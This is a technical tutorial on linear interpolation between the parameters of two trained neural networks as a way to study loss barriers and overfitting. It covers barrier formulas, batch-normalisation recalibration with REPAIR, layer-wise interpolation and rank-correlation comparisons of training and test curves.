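# Linear interpolation between two trained neural networks as a diagnostic of loss surfaces and overfitting

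## What linear interpolation between two networks is

Linear interpolation between two neural networks shows how a network performs at parameter settings between two known ones. A researcher takes two copies of the same network with different parameter values, mixes the values in steps from all of the first copy to all of the second, and measures the loss and error of each mixture. Plotting the loss against the mixing proportion gives a cross-section of the function that training minimises.

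Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced the method in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* to find out whether local minima and similar obstacles hinder the training of neural networks. They mainly interpolated between an untrained network and its trained version, and found few obstacles. They also interpolated between two separately trained networks, and found that the loss rose in the middle.

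### Parameters, loss and error

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a single vector, θ. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes a very small classifier that sorts 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing into ten categories. It has 7,840 weights and 10 biases, so its θ is a point in a space of 7,850 dimensions. Large networks have billions of parameters, and each setting of them is likewise one point in a space with billions of dimensions.

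A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the textbook's example, a picture gets the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which become the probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. The loss on a whole data set is the average over its examples.

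Classification error is a cruder measure, the share of examples for which the most probable class is wrong. The picture above counts as 0 if it shows a chicken and as 1 if it shows a dog. People who use a classifier mostly care about this number, but gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. A tiny change in the parameters almost never alters the predicted class, so the slope of the error is zero nearly everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction.

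Cross-entropy is used instead of the error, and it can change when the error does not. Doubling the three logits to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6 keeps the classes in the same order, so the error stays the same, but the probability of chicken rises to 0.90. The loss falls from 0.37 to 0.11 if the picture shows a chicken and rises from 2.30 to 3.91 if it shows a dog.

### Training, test data and overfitting

Most networks learn by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from small random parameter values. On a small random batch of training examples it computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a short step the opposite way:

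θ ← θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training then repeats the step with the next batch. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives a figure of 450,000 steps for one standard case, training the image classifier ResNet-50 with 90 passes over 1.28 million images in batches of 256. The steps reduce the training objective, which is the average training loss plus any regularisation term, such as a penalty on large weights.

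Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so SGD with a constant learning rate keeps jittering around a minimum instead of settling there. A network that can fit every training example exactly is an exception, because the noise dies away as the fit becomes perfect. The trained networks in an interpolation experiment are therefore usually near a minimum rather than exactly at one.

The goal of training is a network that does well on new data, which low training loss does not guarantee. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates this with two students who prepare for an exam with old papers. One memorises every past answer and scores 100% on recycled questions, but may be unable to answer a new one. The other learns the patterns, gets 90% on the old questions and can expect 90% on new ones too. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training. The network's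 loss or error on this test set estimates how it will do on new data from the same source.

Overfitting is improvement on the training data that does not carry over to held-out data, or that makes results there worse. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the extreme case, in which a network fits its training data exactly while the test error remains significant. Deep networks can often fit even randomly assigned labels, so a training loss near zero is weak evidence of whether a network has overfit.

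### Minima and basins

Every θ has a loss, so one can think of the loss as a height above parameter space. With two parameters, this gives an ordinary landscape with hills and valleys. Nobody can draw the landscape for millions of parameters, but researchers still use the same language and call it the loss surface. A local minimum is a point lower than all nearby points, and a global minimum is the lowest point anywhere. The loss surfaces of deep networks have many local minima.

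A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) requires the region to be convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and requires the loss to rise on leaving it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) is stricter about the interior and requires the loss to be a convex function, up to a small tolerance, over the entire region that a set of trained networks spans. Checking the networks in pairs is not enough to show this, because the loss may be well behaved on the line between every pair while some mixture of three or more networks still performs badly.

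Two trained networks may also sit in different basins. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) describes the risk that the straight line between them may cross a region of high loss, which may make the networks in between useless. A rise in loss along the line above the loss at its two ends is called a barrier.

### The formula

Let θ_A and θ_B be two parameter vectors for the same network architecture, so that the first number in one plays the same part as the first number in the other, and so on down the list. The line between them is

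θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

The two vectors are the endpoints, and α is the interpolation coefficient. The formula returns A at α = 0 and B at α = 1, and at α = 0.5 every parameter is the average of its two values. If a weight is 0.8 in A and −0.4 in B, then at α = 0.25 it is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

For each chosen α, the researcher loads θ(α) into the network, runs the data through it and records the result, without any further training. Many papers use λ for the same coefficient.

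The choice of endpoints is free. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) lists several options besides the start and end of one training run, such as two intermediate stages of a run, or a trained network and an unrelated random initialisation.

An interpolation curve is a measure plotted against α, and one line can have several such curves. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022), for example, defines a loss curve and an error curve on the training data over the same points. The numbers below are invented, with A as a network saved early in training and B as the same network at the end.

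| α | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 15% |

The training loss falls at every step from A to B. The test loss falls until the midpoint, then rises, and is higher at B than at A. The test error falls for longer, to a minimum of 14% at α = 0.75, and then rises by one percentage point.

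Between α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, the test loss rises while the test error falls. The mixture at 0.75 classifies more test pictures correctly, but it is also much more confident about the ones it still gets wrong, as with the doubled logits. A single picture whose true class gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the summed loss, about as much as a dozen pictures like the correctly classified chicken.

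### Mixing weights and mixing predictions

There is another obvious way to combine two networks: run both and average what they output. This is an ensemble, and it is a different operation. Write f(x, θ) for the logits that the network computes from input x with parameters θ. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the two operations separate names. In their WeightMix the logits are

f(x, (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B)

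and in their LogitMix they are

(1 − α)f(x, θ_A) + αf(x, θ_B)

This method interpolates the two networks' parameters, not their outputs. For the small clothing classifier, both approaches give the same logits, because its logits are a linear function of its parameters. Networks with several layers multiply weights by other weights, so the two approaches generally give different results.

Goodfellow and colleagues analysed a toy model with two parameters, y = w₁w₂x, whose task is to output 1 when x = 1. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both solve it perfectly. Averaging the two networks' predictions still gives the correct output of 1, but averaging their weights gives (1.25, 1.25), which outputs 1.5625, for a squared error of about 0.32.

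The practical appeal of replacing an ensemble with a weight average is that it saves compute. An ensemble of k networks takes k times as much compute to run as one network, whereas a weight average is a single network no matter how many networks are averaged. According to *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025), people rely on this replacement when the parameters come from similar training trajectories, because the output of the averaged weights is then approximately the average of the outputs.

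Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, compared averaging networks' weights with ensembling, which averages their outputs. They used versions of the image model CLIP, all fine-tuned from the same starting point to classify ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet, the best single version reached 80.38% accuracy, an ensemble 81.19%, and a plain average of all the weights 79.97%. On five test sets with pictures unlike those used in training, the averaged weights did better than the ensemble, at 51.45% against 50.77%. The two methods are therefore similar but not equivalent, even for networks trained from the same starting point. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the difference in loss partly to how sharply the loss curves along the line between the networks.

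Mistakenly interpolating the two networks' logits instead of their weights would hide any loss barrier between them, and the error is easy to miss. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits can never exceed the corresponding average of the two networks' losses.

### The line and the path of training

When the endpoints are the beginning and end of a training run, the interpolation curve is not a history of that run, because SGD takes a winding route through parameter space. Goodfellow and colleagues state that SGD does not follow the straight line, though the two coincide at the beginning and end. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) likewise contrasts the often smooth descent along the line with the networks' "highly non-linear training dynamics". The mixture at α = 0.5 in the table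 is therefore not the network halfway through training, and training probably never came near it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used linear interpolation because ordinary learning curves, which plot the loss over time along the optimiser's path, are ambiguous. When a learning curve bounces up and down, the surface may be bumpy, or the optimiser may be changing direction because of noise in its batches. When the curve goes flat, the parameters may be stuck in a flat region or moving around a large obstacle. Plotting the loss along a straight line removes the effect of the optimiser's movements, but it shows points that the optimiser did not visit.

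In the toy model, every point with w₂ = 1/w₁ solves the task, so the loss is zero all along that curve from (2, ½) to (½, 2), while the straight line between those points leaves the curve. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* notes that researchers have also found curved low-loss paths between trained deep networks. A barrier on the straight line therefore does not show that high loss surrounds either network.

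### What researchers use it for

One use is to see whether the loss falls steadily from one endpoint to the other, stays flat for a long stretch, or rises over a barrier. In the table, the training loss falls across all five points, so there is no sign of a barrier between the early network and the finished one. Checking the shape of the loss surface in this way was the original use, and it needs only a single curve.

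The other use is to compare two or more curves to see whether different measures are lowest at the same place. Training minimises one quantity in the hope of improving another, but the parameters that are best for one may not be best for the other. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with an invented function of one variable, in which the loss on the whole population has its minimum near 1.1, while the bumpier loss on a finite training sample has its minimum at 1.0. A real network has far too many parameters to plot this way, but a line through its parameter space has only one coordinate, so every measure can be plotted against it. In the table, the training loss is lowest at α = 1, the test loss at α = 0.5 and the test error at α = 0.75. Choosing by training loss alone would therefore mean keeping B, even though the mixture at α = 0.75 misclassifies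 fewer test pictures.

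## Setting up the line: endpoints, grid, normalisation and measures

An interpolation curve describes only the line segment between its two endpoints in parameter space, so the choice of endpoints determines which question the experiment can answer.

| Question | Endpoint at α = 0 | Endpoint at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do random choices in training change where a network ends up? | Run with one random seed | Run with another seed |
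| Do two training methods find different solutions? | Network from one method | Network from the other |
| Did the last part of training help or overfit? | Earlier checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
| Does the loss fall steadily from start to finish? | Untrained network | Trained network |
| What did fine-tuning change? | Pretrained network | Fine-tuned network |

### Choosing the endpoints

The result is easiest to interpret when the endpoints differ in only one way. A random seed usually controls the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and data augmentation (random crops and flips of images). Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, isolated data order and augmentation by training two copies of one network, with the same initial weights, using different orders and augmentations. They also made the copies later,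 after k steps of shared training, to find out when these random choices stop mattering. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, kept the initial weights and random choices the same in most of their experiments and trained each copy on a different subset of the data.

If runs of two training methods start from different weights, a barrier between them may come from the starting weights rather than the methods. Interpolating between two runs of the same method gives a baseline.

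Researchers who interpolate between checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, have to decide in advance when to save them. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, saved at iterations 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, then every 1,000 iterations from 2,000. Closely spaced early checkpoints matter because the network changes fastest at the start. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* joins a run's best checkpoint to its last, for networks that began to overfit a set of chest X-rays.

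A network pretrained on 1,000 classes and fine-tuned on ten has a new output layer, whose weights have no counterpart in the pretrained network to interpolate with. The usable endpoint is therefore the network at the start of fine-tuning, with the new output layer already in place.

Swapping hidden units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. If two networks start from different initial weights, unit 5 in one may therefore play the same role as unit 12 in the other, and the interpolation formula will average two unrelated units. Permutation alignment first reorders one network's units to match the other's. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, do this by running a batch of training data through both networks and choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation between paired units. In networks with residual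 connections, which add a layer's input to its output, all layers that feed the same sum must share one reordering, or the reordered network will compute something different.

### Choosing the grid

Researchers have used 25 equally spaced values of α (Kiss and colleagues), 30 (Frankle and colleagues), 50 (Lucas and colleagues) and 100 (Frankle). Narrower features in the curve require more values. A coarse grid can miss a peak, so the barrier it gives is at most the true barrier.

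To check whether their grid was too coarse, Goodfellow and colleagues used 200 values of α across the whole line, another 200 between 0 and 0.01, and another 200 between 0.99 and 1. The finer grids revealed no small obstacles for a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a closer look near α = 0 showed a shallow barrier that was invisible at full scale.

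Narrow features also occur at the other end. When Frankle interpolated from an untrained to a trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 100 points showed no fall in loss before the trained network itself, so the whole descent fits into roughly the last hundredth of the line. Kiss and colleagues found small peaks in test accuracy near α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 between aligned networks. The five-point grid in the previous section's invented example would have missed both. A reasonable routine is to start with 25 to 50 even steps, then add points near both endpoints and wherever neighbouring values differ a lot.

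The formula also works for α below 0 or above 1. If a weight is 0.8 in A and −0.4 in B, then at α = 1.25 it is −0.25 × 0.8 + 1.25 × (−0.4) = −0.7, which is past B on the same line. Extending the line shows whether an endpoint lies in the middle of a low-loss region or at its edge. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* extends the line beyond pairs of fine-tuned networks until the loss rises, to find the boundary of the basin they share. Keskar and colleagues, who compared small-batch with large-batch training, ran α from −1 to 2.

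### Choosing the data

Each point on the grid requires a full pass over every data set in use. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the loss over the whole training set, because that is the function SGD approximates with small batches. Frankle used only the test set, since a hundred passes over ImageNet's training images for every pair of endpoints would have taken too much computation. A compromise is to evaluate every α on the same random subset of the training data.

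Test data alone is enough for some questions. Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier between two runs on both training and test data. The two barriers were nearly identical for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the training barrier was slightly higher on ImageNet. A study of overfitting always needs both sets, because overfitting is a gap between training and test performance.

Choosing the best α on the test set and then reporting the test result at that α overstates performance. Kiss and colleagues measured the effect on 50 pairs of wide networks without alignment. When they fixed the values of α using training data, the mixtures were on average 0.073 percentage points less accurate than the nearer endpoint. The same pairs showed a gain of 0.056 points when they searched for the best α on the test set. In later experiments, they chose the coefficients on one half of the test data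 and reported results on the other.

### Why batch normalisation breaks a naive interpolation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale. During training, such a layer normalises each channel (the output of one filter) by subtracting the channel's mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The layer also keeps running averages of the batch means and variances, and after training it uses them instead of the current batch's statistics.

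The learned scale and shift are ordinary parameters, so the interpolation formula applies to them as to any weight. The stored statistics, however, measure the activations of one particular network, and a mixture at α = 0.5 has activations that neither endpoint had. Averaging the endpoints' stored statistics does not help, and *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) calls the result mathematically invalid for non-linear networks.

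The error is easiest to see for a unit in the first layer, before the non-linearity. Both networks receive the same input there, so the mixed unit's signal is exactly the mixture of the two original signals:

X(α) = (1 − α)X_A + αX_B

Its variance is

Var X(α) = (1 − α)² Var X_A + α² Var X_B + 2α(1 − α) Cov(X_A, X_B)

If both signals have variance 1 and are independent, the interpolated signal's variance at α = 0.5 is ¼ + ¼ + 0 = ½, but the average of the two stored variances is still 1. The layer therefore divides by 1 instead of √½, about 0.71, and passes on a signal that is too weak.

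Alignment reduces the loss of variance but doesn't eliminate it. Jordan and colleagues found that matched units in two aligned networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so the midpoint keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of the endpoints' variance. Only a correlation of 1 would keep all of it. The formula is exact only in the first layer, but the loss probably compounds with depth. If every layer kept 70%, about 3% would remain after ten layers.

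Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse, and their measurements agree with the rough argument. In a mixture of two 35-layer networks trained on MNIST, the variance fell almost to zero by the last layer. In the image networks VGG and ResNet-50, it fell more than tenfold. A network whose last layers barely respond to the input cannot distinguish one image from another, however good its weights are.

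### Recomputing the statistics

The standard remedy is to recompute the normalisation statistics at every point on the line. Lucas and colleagues reset them at each point and ran one full epoch (one pass over the training data) to collect new ones. They used 50 values of α, so each curve required 50 extra epochs. The new statistics make the measurement consistent with training, where the layer normalises each signal by its actual mean and variance.

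A full epoch is probably unnecessary. *SAM-on-the-Curve* uses 100 forward passes per point, without gradients. It runs them on uncorrupted training data so that no information about the test conditions leaks into the statistics. Jordan and colleagues found that about 5,000 training examples are enough for their version of the correction.

The usual shortcut for recomputing the statistics is to put the network in training mode and let the running averages build up, but the result then depends on how the images fall into batches. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released networks from research on making networks forget training data, avoids this by fitting the layers in order, so that each layer's final statistics come from inputs that already reflect the finished layers below it. In the audit's checks, neither the order of the images nor the batch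 size then affected accuracy.

The statistics should also be recomputed on images prepared the same way as in the original training. The audited networks had collected their original statistics on images with the random changes used in training. Recomputing them on images prepared for evaluation shifted the audit's measurements by more than two percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects that interpolation studies report.

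When aligning networks, *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) reorders the stored normalisation statistics together with the weights. Otherwise, the reordered network would normalise each channel with another channel's statistics and lose accuracy even before interpolation.

A useful check is to evaluate both endpoints as saved and again after recomputation. If an endpoint's two results differ noticeably, the recomputation is at fault.

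### REPAIR

Recomputing statistics helps only if the network has batch normalisation. Jordan and colleagues designed REPAIR for the general case. For every chosen channel it sets a target mean and standard deviation, each interpolated between the endpoints:

mean(α) = (1 − α) mean_A + α mean_B

std(α) = (1 − α) std_A + α std_B

The method then rescales and shifts the channel to meet both targets. In the example with correlation 0.4, the midpoint signal has a standard deviation of √0.7, about 0.84, and the target is 1, so the scaling factor is about 1.2.

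Jordan and colleagues give two ways to find the factors. The one that needs less computation uses the variance formula above. It requires only the variances and covariances of the endpoints' signals, so one measurement gives the factors for every α. The factors are exact in the first layer and approximate in deeper ones. On MNIST, this method kept the midpoint of fully connected networks above 90% accuracy up to a depth of 27 layers, compared with 6 layers without correction. It was not enough for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

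The exact version works in these steps:

1. Run about 5,000 training examples through both endpoints and record each channel's mean and standard deviation.
2. Insert a temporary batch normalisation layer after each chosen layer of the mixture, with the target standard deviation as its scale and the target mean as its shift.
3. Run the training examples through the mixture, so that the temporary layers can measure the collapsed signals and undo the collapse. Keep any original batch normalisation layers frozen.
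4. Freeze the temporary layers. If the result must fit the original architecture, merge their scales and shifts into the preceding weights.

Correcting the activations' scale can greatly increase accuracy at the midpoint. For two aligned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with 95.5% test accuracy, the correction raised midpoint accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, so nearly all of the apparent barrier was an artefact of scale. For two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, it raised midpoint accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, which still leaves a barrier of 20 percentage points.

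In a network with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, applying REPAIR to those layers' outputs is mathematically the same as resetting the stored statistics. Also correcting the outputs of whole residual blocks raised the ResNet-50 midpoint's accuracy from 53.2% to 56.5%. Both treatments still require the networks to be aligned. Without alignment, REPAIR helped near the endpoints, but performance in the middle of the line remained poor.

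Some networks use layer normalisation, which normalises each example by its own statistics at test time and stores no statistics from training. Their mixtures lose much less accuracy than those of networks with batch normalisation. In an experiment with ResNet-20 networks eight times the usual width, Jordan and colleagues measured a midpoint accuracy of 90.3% with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation, both before correction. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4% respectively.

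They use the difference to explain why Singh and Jaggi found a barrier of 16 percentage points between aligned ResNets, while Ainsworth and colleagues, who had replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, found almost none.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired network is no longer strictly a point on the straight line, because REPAIR changes the scale of its activations. A low barrier after REPAIR therefore supports a weaker claim than a low barrier without it. Plotting both curves shows how much REPAIR lowers the barrier.

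### Dropout and data augmentation

Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and data augmentation changes each image at random. Either one makes the measured loss vary slightly between evaluations at the same α. This noise hardly matters on a coarse plot, but on a fine grid it can look like bumps in the loss surface. Goodfellow and colleagues had this problem with dropout and left it out of the networks in their finest-grained experiments.

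The common solution is to evaluate with dropout off and with unaltered images. This gives a smooth curve, but the loss it plots differs slightly from the one the optimiser minimised, which included both kinds of randomness. To plot the training objective itself, a researcher can draw one set of dropout masks and augmented images and reuse it at every α, so that the noise shifts the whole curve in much the same way instead of making it jagged.

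### Measuring the height of a barrier

The most common definition takes the highest loss on the line and subtracts the average of the two endpoint losses:

height = max L(θ(α)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Frankle and colleagues apply it to classification error and count a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier, to allow for noise. *Model Merging* (2026) states the definition for endpoints with roughly equal loss. This condition matters because if one endpoint is worse than the other, its own loss already lies above the average of the two.

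A variant, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) credits to Entezari and colleagues, subtracts a straight line between the endpoint losses instead:

height = max [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

If the endpoint losses are 0.20 and 0.30 and the loss peaks at 0.90 at the midpoint, both definitions give a barrier of 0.65, because the average endpoint loss and the straight line at α = 0.5 are both 0.25. If the loss instead rises linearly from 0.20 to 0.30, there is no barrier, but the first formula, which subtracts the average, gives 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The variant, which subtracts the straight line, gives 0. The table adds two invented cases.

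| Endpoint losses | Shape of the curve | Minus the average | Minus the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.30 | Peak of 0.90 at α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | Peak of 0.90 at α = 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | Straight climb | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2.30 and 0.10 | Flat at 2.30 until α = 0.9, then a fall | 1.10 | 1.98 |

The last row resembles a line from an untrained to a trained network. The loss never rises along it, yet both formulas give a large barrier. These formulas suit pairs of trained networks. For a line that starts at an untrained network, the sensible measure is the largest rise in loss from any point to one nearer the trained network, which Lucas and colleagues use.

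The word "barrier" is also used more loosely. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* counts any stretch of rising loss as a barrier. Hepburn and colleagues sometimes found mixtures with lower loss than either endpoint, where the loss curve had two dips and a bump between them. If the endpoints are at 0.50, the dips at 0.40 and the midpoint at 0.48, both formulas give 0 because the bump stays below the endpoints. In such cases, Hepburn and colleagues measure the bump from the average of the dips, which gives 0.08.

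They also report the change in accuracy, because accuracy can fall by up to 15% even when the loss barrier is small, between 0.1 and 1 in some of their results. Unlike loss, error has an upper limit. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so two networks with 5% error cannot have an error barrier much above 85 percentage points.

*Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) points out that an absolute barrier does not show how serious the loss of performance is on tasks of different difficulty. According to Hepburn and colleagues, the paper corrects for this by dividing the barrier by the endpoints' average test accuracy. A 10-point drop is half the accuracy of a network that scores 20% and about a tenth for one that scores 95%.

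### Interpolating one layer at a time

A curve for the whole network does not show which layers cause its shape. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, move one module at a time, where a module is a single linear operation such as one convolution. Module ℓ travels from its initial to its trained value, while every other module stays at its trained value:

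θ_ℓ(α) = (1 − α)θ_ℓ(initial) + αθ_ℓ(trained)

Every such curve ends at the same trained network at α = 1. At α = 0, only one module has returned to its starting values, so the network is not the untrained one. The batch normalisation statistics need recomputing here too, because changing one layer alters the activations in all later layers. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* interpolates whole convolutional blocks together, which gives fewer curves to compare.

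Chatterji and colleagues also turn the procedure into a number, the module's criticality. They add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the module at each position α, and keep the combinations for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit. The criticality is the smallest value, among these combinations, of

α² × (distance between initial and trained weights)² / σ²

Suppose two modules have both moved a distance of 10 during training. The first still works at α = 0.2 with noise of σ = 0.1, so it can be moved most of the way back to its initial values. Its criticality is 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. The second fails below α = 0.9 and tolerates only σ = 0.05, so its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400. The network depends much more on the exact weights of the second module.

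*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* changes the procedure in three ways. It scales the noise to the size of the module's weights, follows the optimiser's actual path as well as the straight line, and starts from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one.

### The whole procedure

In the pseudocode below, A and B contain the weights, biases and learned normalisation parameters, but not the stored statistics.

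```
choose A, B, a list of alphas that includes 0 and 1,
       calibration images C (from the training set),
       evaluation sets D (for example training and test data)

if A and B start from different initial weights and the
   question allows for reordered units:
    B = align B's hidden units with A's

for each alpha in the list:
    load (1 - alpha) * A + alpha * B into the network
    if the network has batch normalisation:
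        reset its stored means and variances
        run C through it, with dropout off and no weight updates
        store the new means and variances
    switch the network to evaluation mode
    for each data set in D:
        record the loss and the error at this alpha

for each data set, using only alphas from 0 to 1:
    m = (loss at 0 + loss at 1) / 2
    height_1 = largest value of: loss at alpha - m
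    height_2 = largest value of: loss at alpha
               - (1 - alpha) * loss at 0 - alpha * loss at 1
```

For one layer at a time, the loading step changes only that layer and leaves the others at their trained values.

A single pair of networks is weak evidence because barriers can appear for some random seeds and not for others, as *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* reports for a ResNet-18 trained without a penalty on large weights. That paper averages most results over ten runs, while Frankle and colleagues use nine combinations of initial weights and data orders, and Kiss and colleagues use 50 pairs. The barrier should be computed for each run before averaging, because if the runs peak at different values of α, the average curve is flatter than any single run's.

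Another researcher can interpret or repeat the experiment if the write-up gives:

- how each endpoint arose, which random choices the two runs shared, and whether alignment came first
- the number of seeds or pairs, with the spread between them and preferably the individual curves
- the values of α, including any finer grid near the endpoints or extension beyond them
- the data behind each curve, with the number of examples, the image preparation and the treatment of dropout
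- the data used to choose α, if the result concerns a best mixture
- the treatment of normalisation, including how many images the recomputation used, and the uncorrected curve if REPAIR played a part
- the barrier formula, and whether it applies to loss or to error

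## Plotting several losses on one line and checking whether they agree

Plotting several losses over the same values of α can show whether a lower training objective goes with better test performance, because at each α all the losses are measured on the same network. If the training objective falls from one point on the line to another while the test error rises, the objective ranks those two networks in the wrong order.

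### Which curves to plot

Five curves cover most questions:

- the training objective exactly as the optimiser minimised it, including any penalty or weighting of examples
- the training loss without regularisation
- the test loss
- the test error
- any rival objective, meaning another quantity that the network could have been trained on instead

The training objective and the plain training loss can have quite different shapes. Weight decay, the most common form of regularisation, adds a penalty c‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and c sets the strength. Along the line, this sum is

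‖θ(α)‖² = (1 − α)²‖θ_A‖² + 2α(1 − α)θ_A·θ_B + α²‖θ_B‖²

The term θ_A·θ_B is the sum of the products of each parameter of A and its counterpart in B. It is zero when the two parameter vectors are at right angles, and Hepburn and colleagues found fully connected networks for which this is nearly true. If two vectors at right angles are equally long, the penalty at the midpoint is half the penalty at either endpoint. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 at each endpoint and 0.1 at the midpoint, and the plain training loss is 0.1 higher at the midpoint than at the endpoints. The training objective is then the same at all three points, so a plot of the objective alone would not show the rise in the loss.

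The test loss uses the same formula as the plain training loss, so the gap between the two curves shows how much worse the network does on new data at each α. Other pairs of curves have different units or include different terms, so their heights are not comparable. The checks below therefore use only the order of the values on each curve and the position of the lowest one.

### The three checks

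1. Do the curves rank the endpoints alike? If the training objective is lower at B than at A, the test loss and test error should be lower at B too.
2. Do their lowest points coincide? Each curve has a value of α at which it is lowest, and these values should be close together.
3. Do they rank the points in between alike? A rank correlation over the whole grid measures this.

The rank correlation compares two orderings. Number the grid points from lowest to highest on one curve, do the same for the other curve, and let d be the difference between a point's two numbers. With n points and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

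ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, with tied points each given the average of their ranks. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In the invented five-point table from the introduction, the training losses from α = 0 to α = 1 have the ranks 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the test losses have the ranks 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. The rank differences are 1, 2, 2, −1 and −4, and their squares add up to 26, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The same calculation gives ρ for the other pairs of losses.

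| Curves | Same endpoint is better? | Lowest points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss and test loss | No | α = 1 and α = 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Training loss and test error | Yes | α = 1 and α = 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Test loss and test error | No | α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 | 0.10 |

In this example, the training loss tracks the test error fairly well but the test loss poorly. A researcher who plotted only the test error would reach a different conclusion from one who plotted only the test loss.

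If each curve has a single dip, the two measures conflict only between their lowest points. There the curves slope in opposite directions, so a small step along the line that improves one measure worsens the other. Outside that stretch the curves slope the same way, and a small step improves both measures or worsens both. In the table, training loss and test error conflict between α = 0.75 and α = 1.

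Extra points near one endpoint give that part of the line more influence on the rank correlation, so the calculation should use evenly spaced points even if the plot has a finer grid in places. Neighbouring points are also nearly the same network, so 50 points provide far fewer than 50 independent observations, and the usual significance tests for a rank correlation do not apply.

Small differences in test error may be chance. Kiss and colleagues compared a network's predictions on 10,000 test pictures with those of a mixture at α = 0.1 on the line to a second, aligned network. On average, the mixture corrected about 60 of the network's mistakes and made about 40 new ones, a net gain of 20 pictures, or 0.2 percentage points. If corrections and new mistakes were equally likely, the net change over 100 changed pictures would typically be about √100 = 10 pictures either way. A gain of 20 in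 one pair of networks would therefore be only moderate evidence, but this gain is convincing because it is an average over 50 pairs.

### A worked example: scaling a classifier's outputs

The curves can disagree even on a simple line. In a two-class classifier, the margin m of an example is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The classifier is right when m is positive, and its cross-entropy on the example is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

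Let B be a copy of network A with the last layer's weights and biases doubled. Moving along the line from A to B then multiplies all the scores by s = 1 + α. Suppose that in A every training example has a margin of 2, as do nine of every ten test examples. The tenth test example has a margin of −2, so it is misclassified.

At scale s, the training loss is

ln(1 + e^(−2s))

and the test loss is

0.9 ln(1 + e^(−2s)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(2s)) = ln(1 + e^(−2s)) + 0.2s

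The test loss is thus the training loss plus a term that grows steadily with the scale and comes entirely from the one wrong example in ten.

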